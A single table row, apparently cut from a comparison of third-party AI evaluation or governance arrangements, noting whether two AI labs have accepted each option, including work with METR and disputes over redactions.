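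| Acceptance by both labs | Both have used it, but Anthropic reportedly declined in September | Both have signed agreements | Both have worked with METR, with disputes over redactions | Both are founders, but other developers may object |
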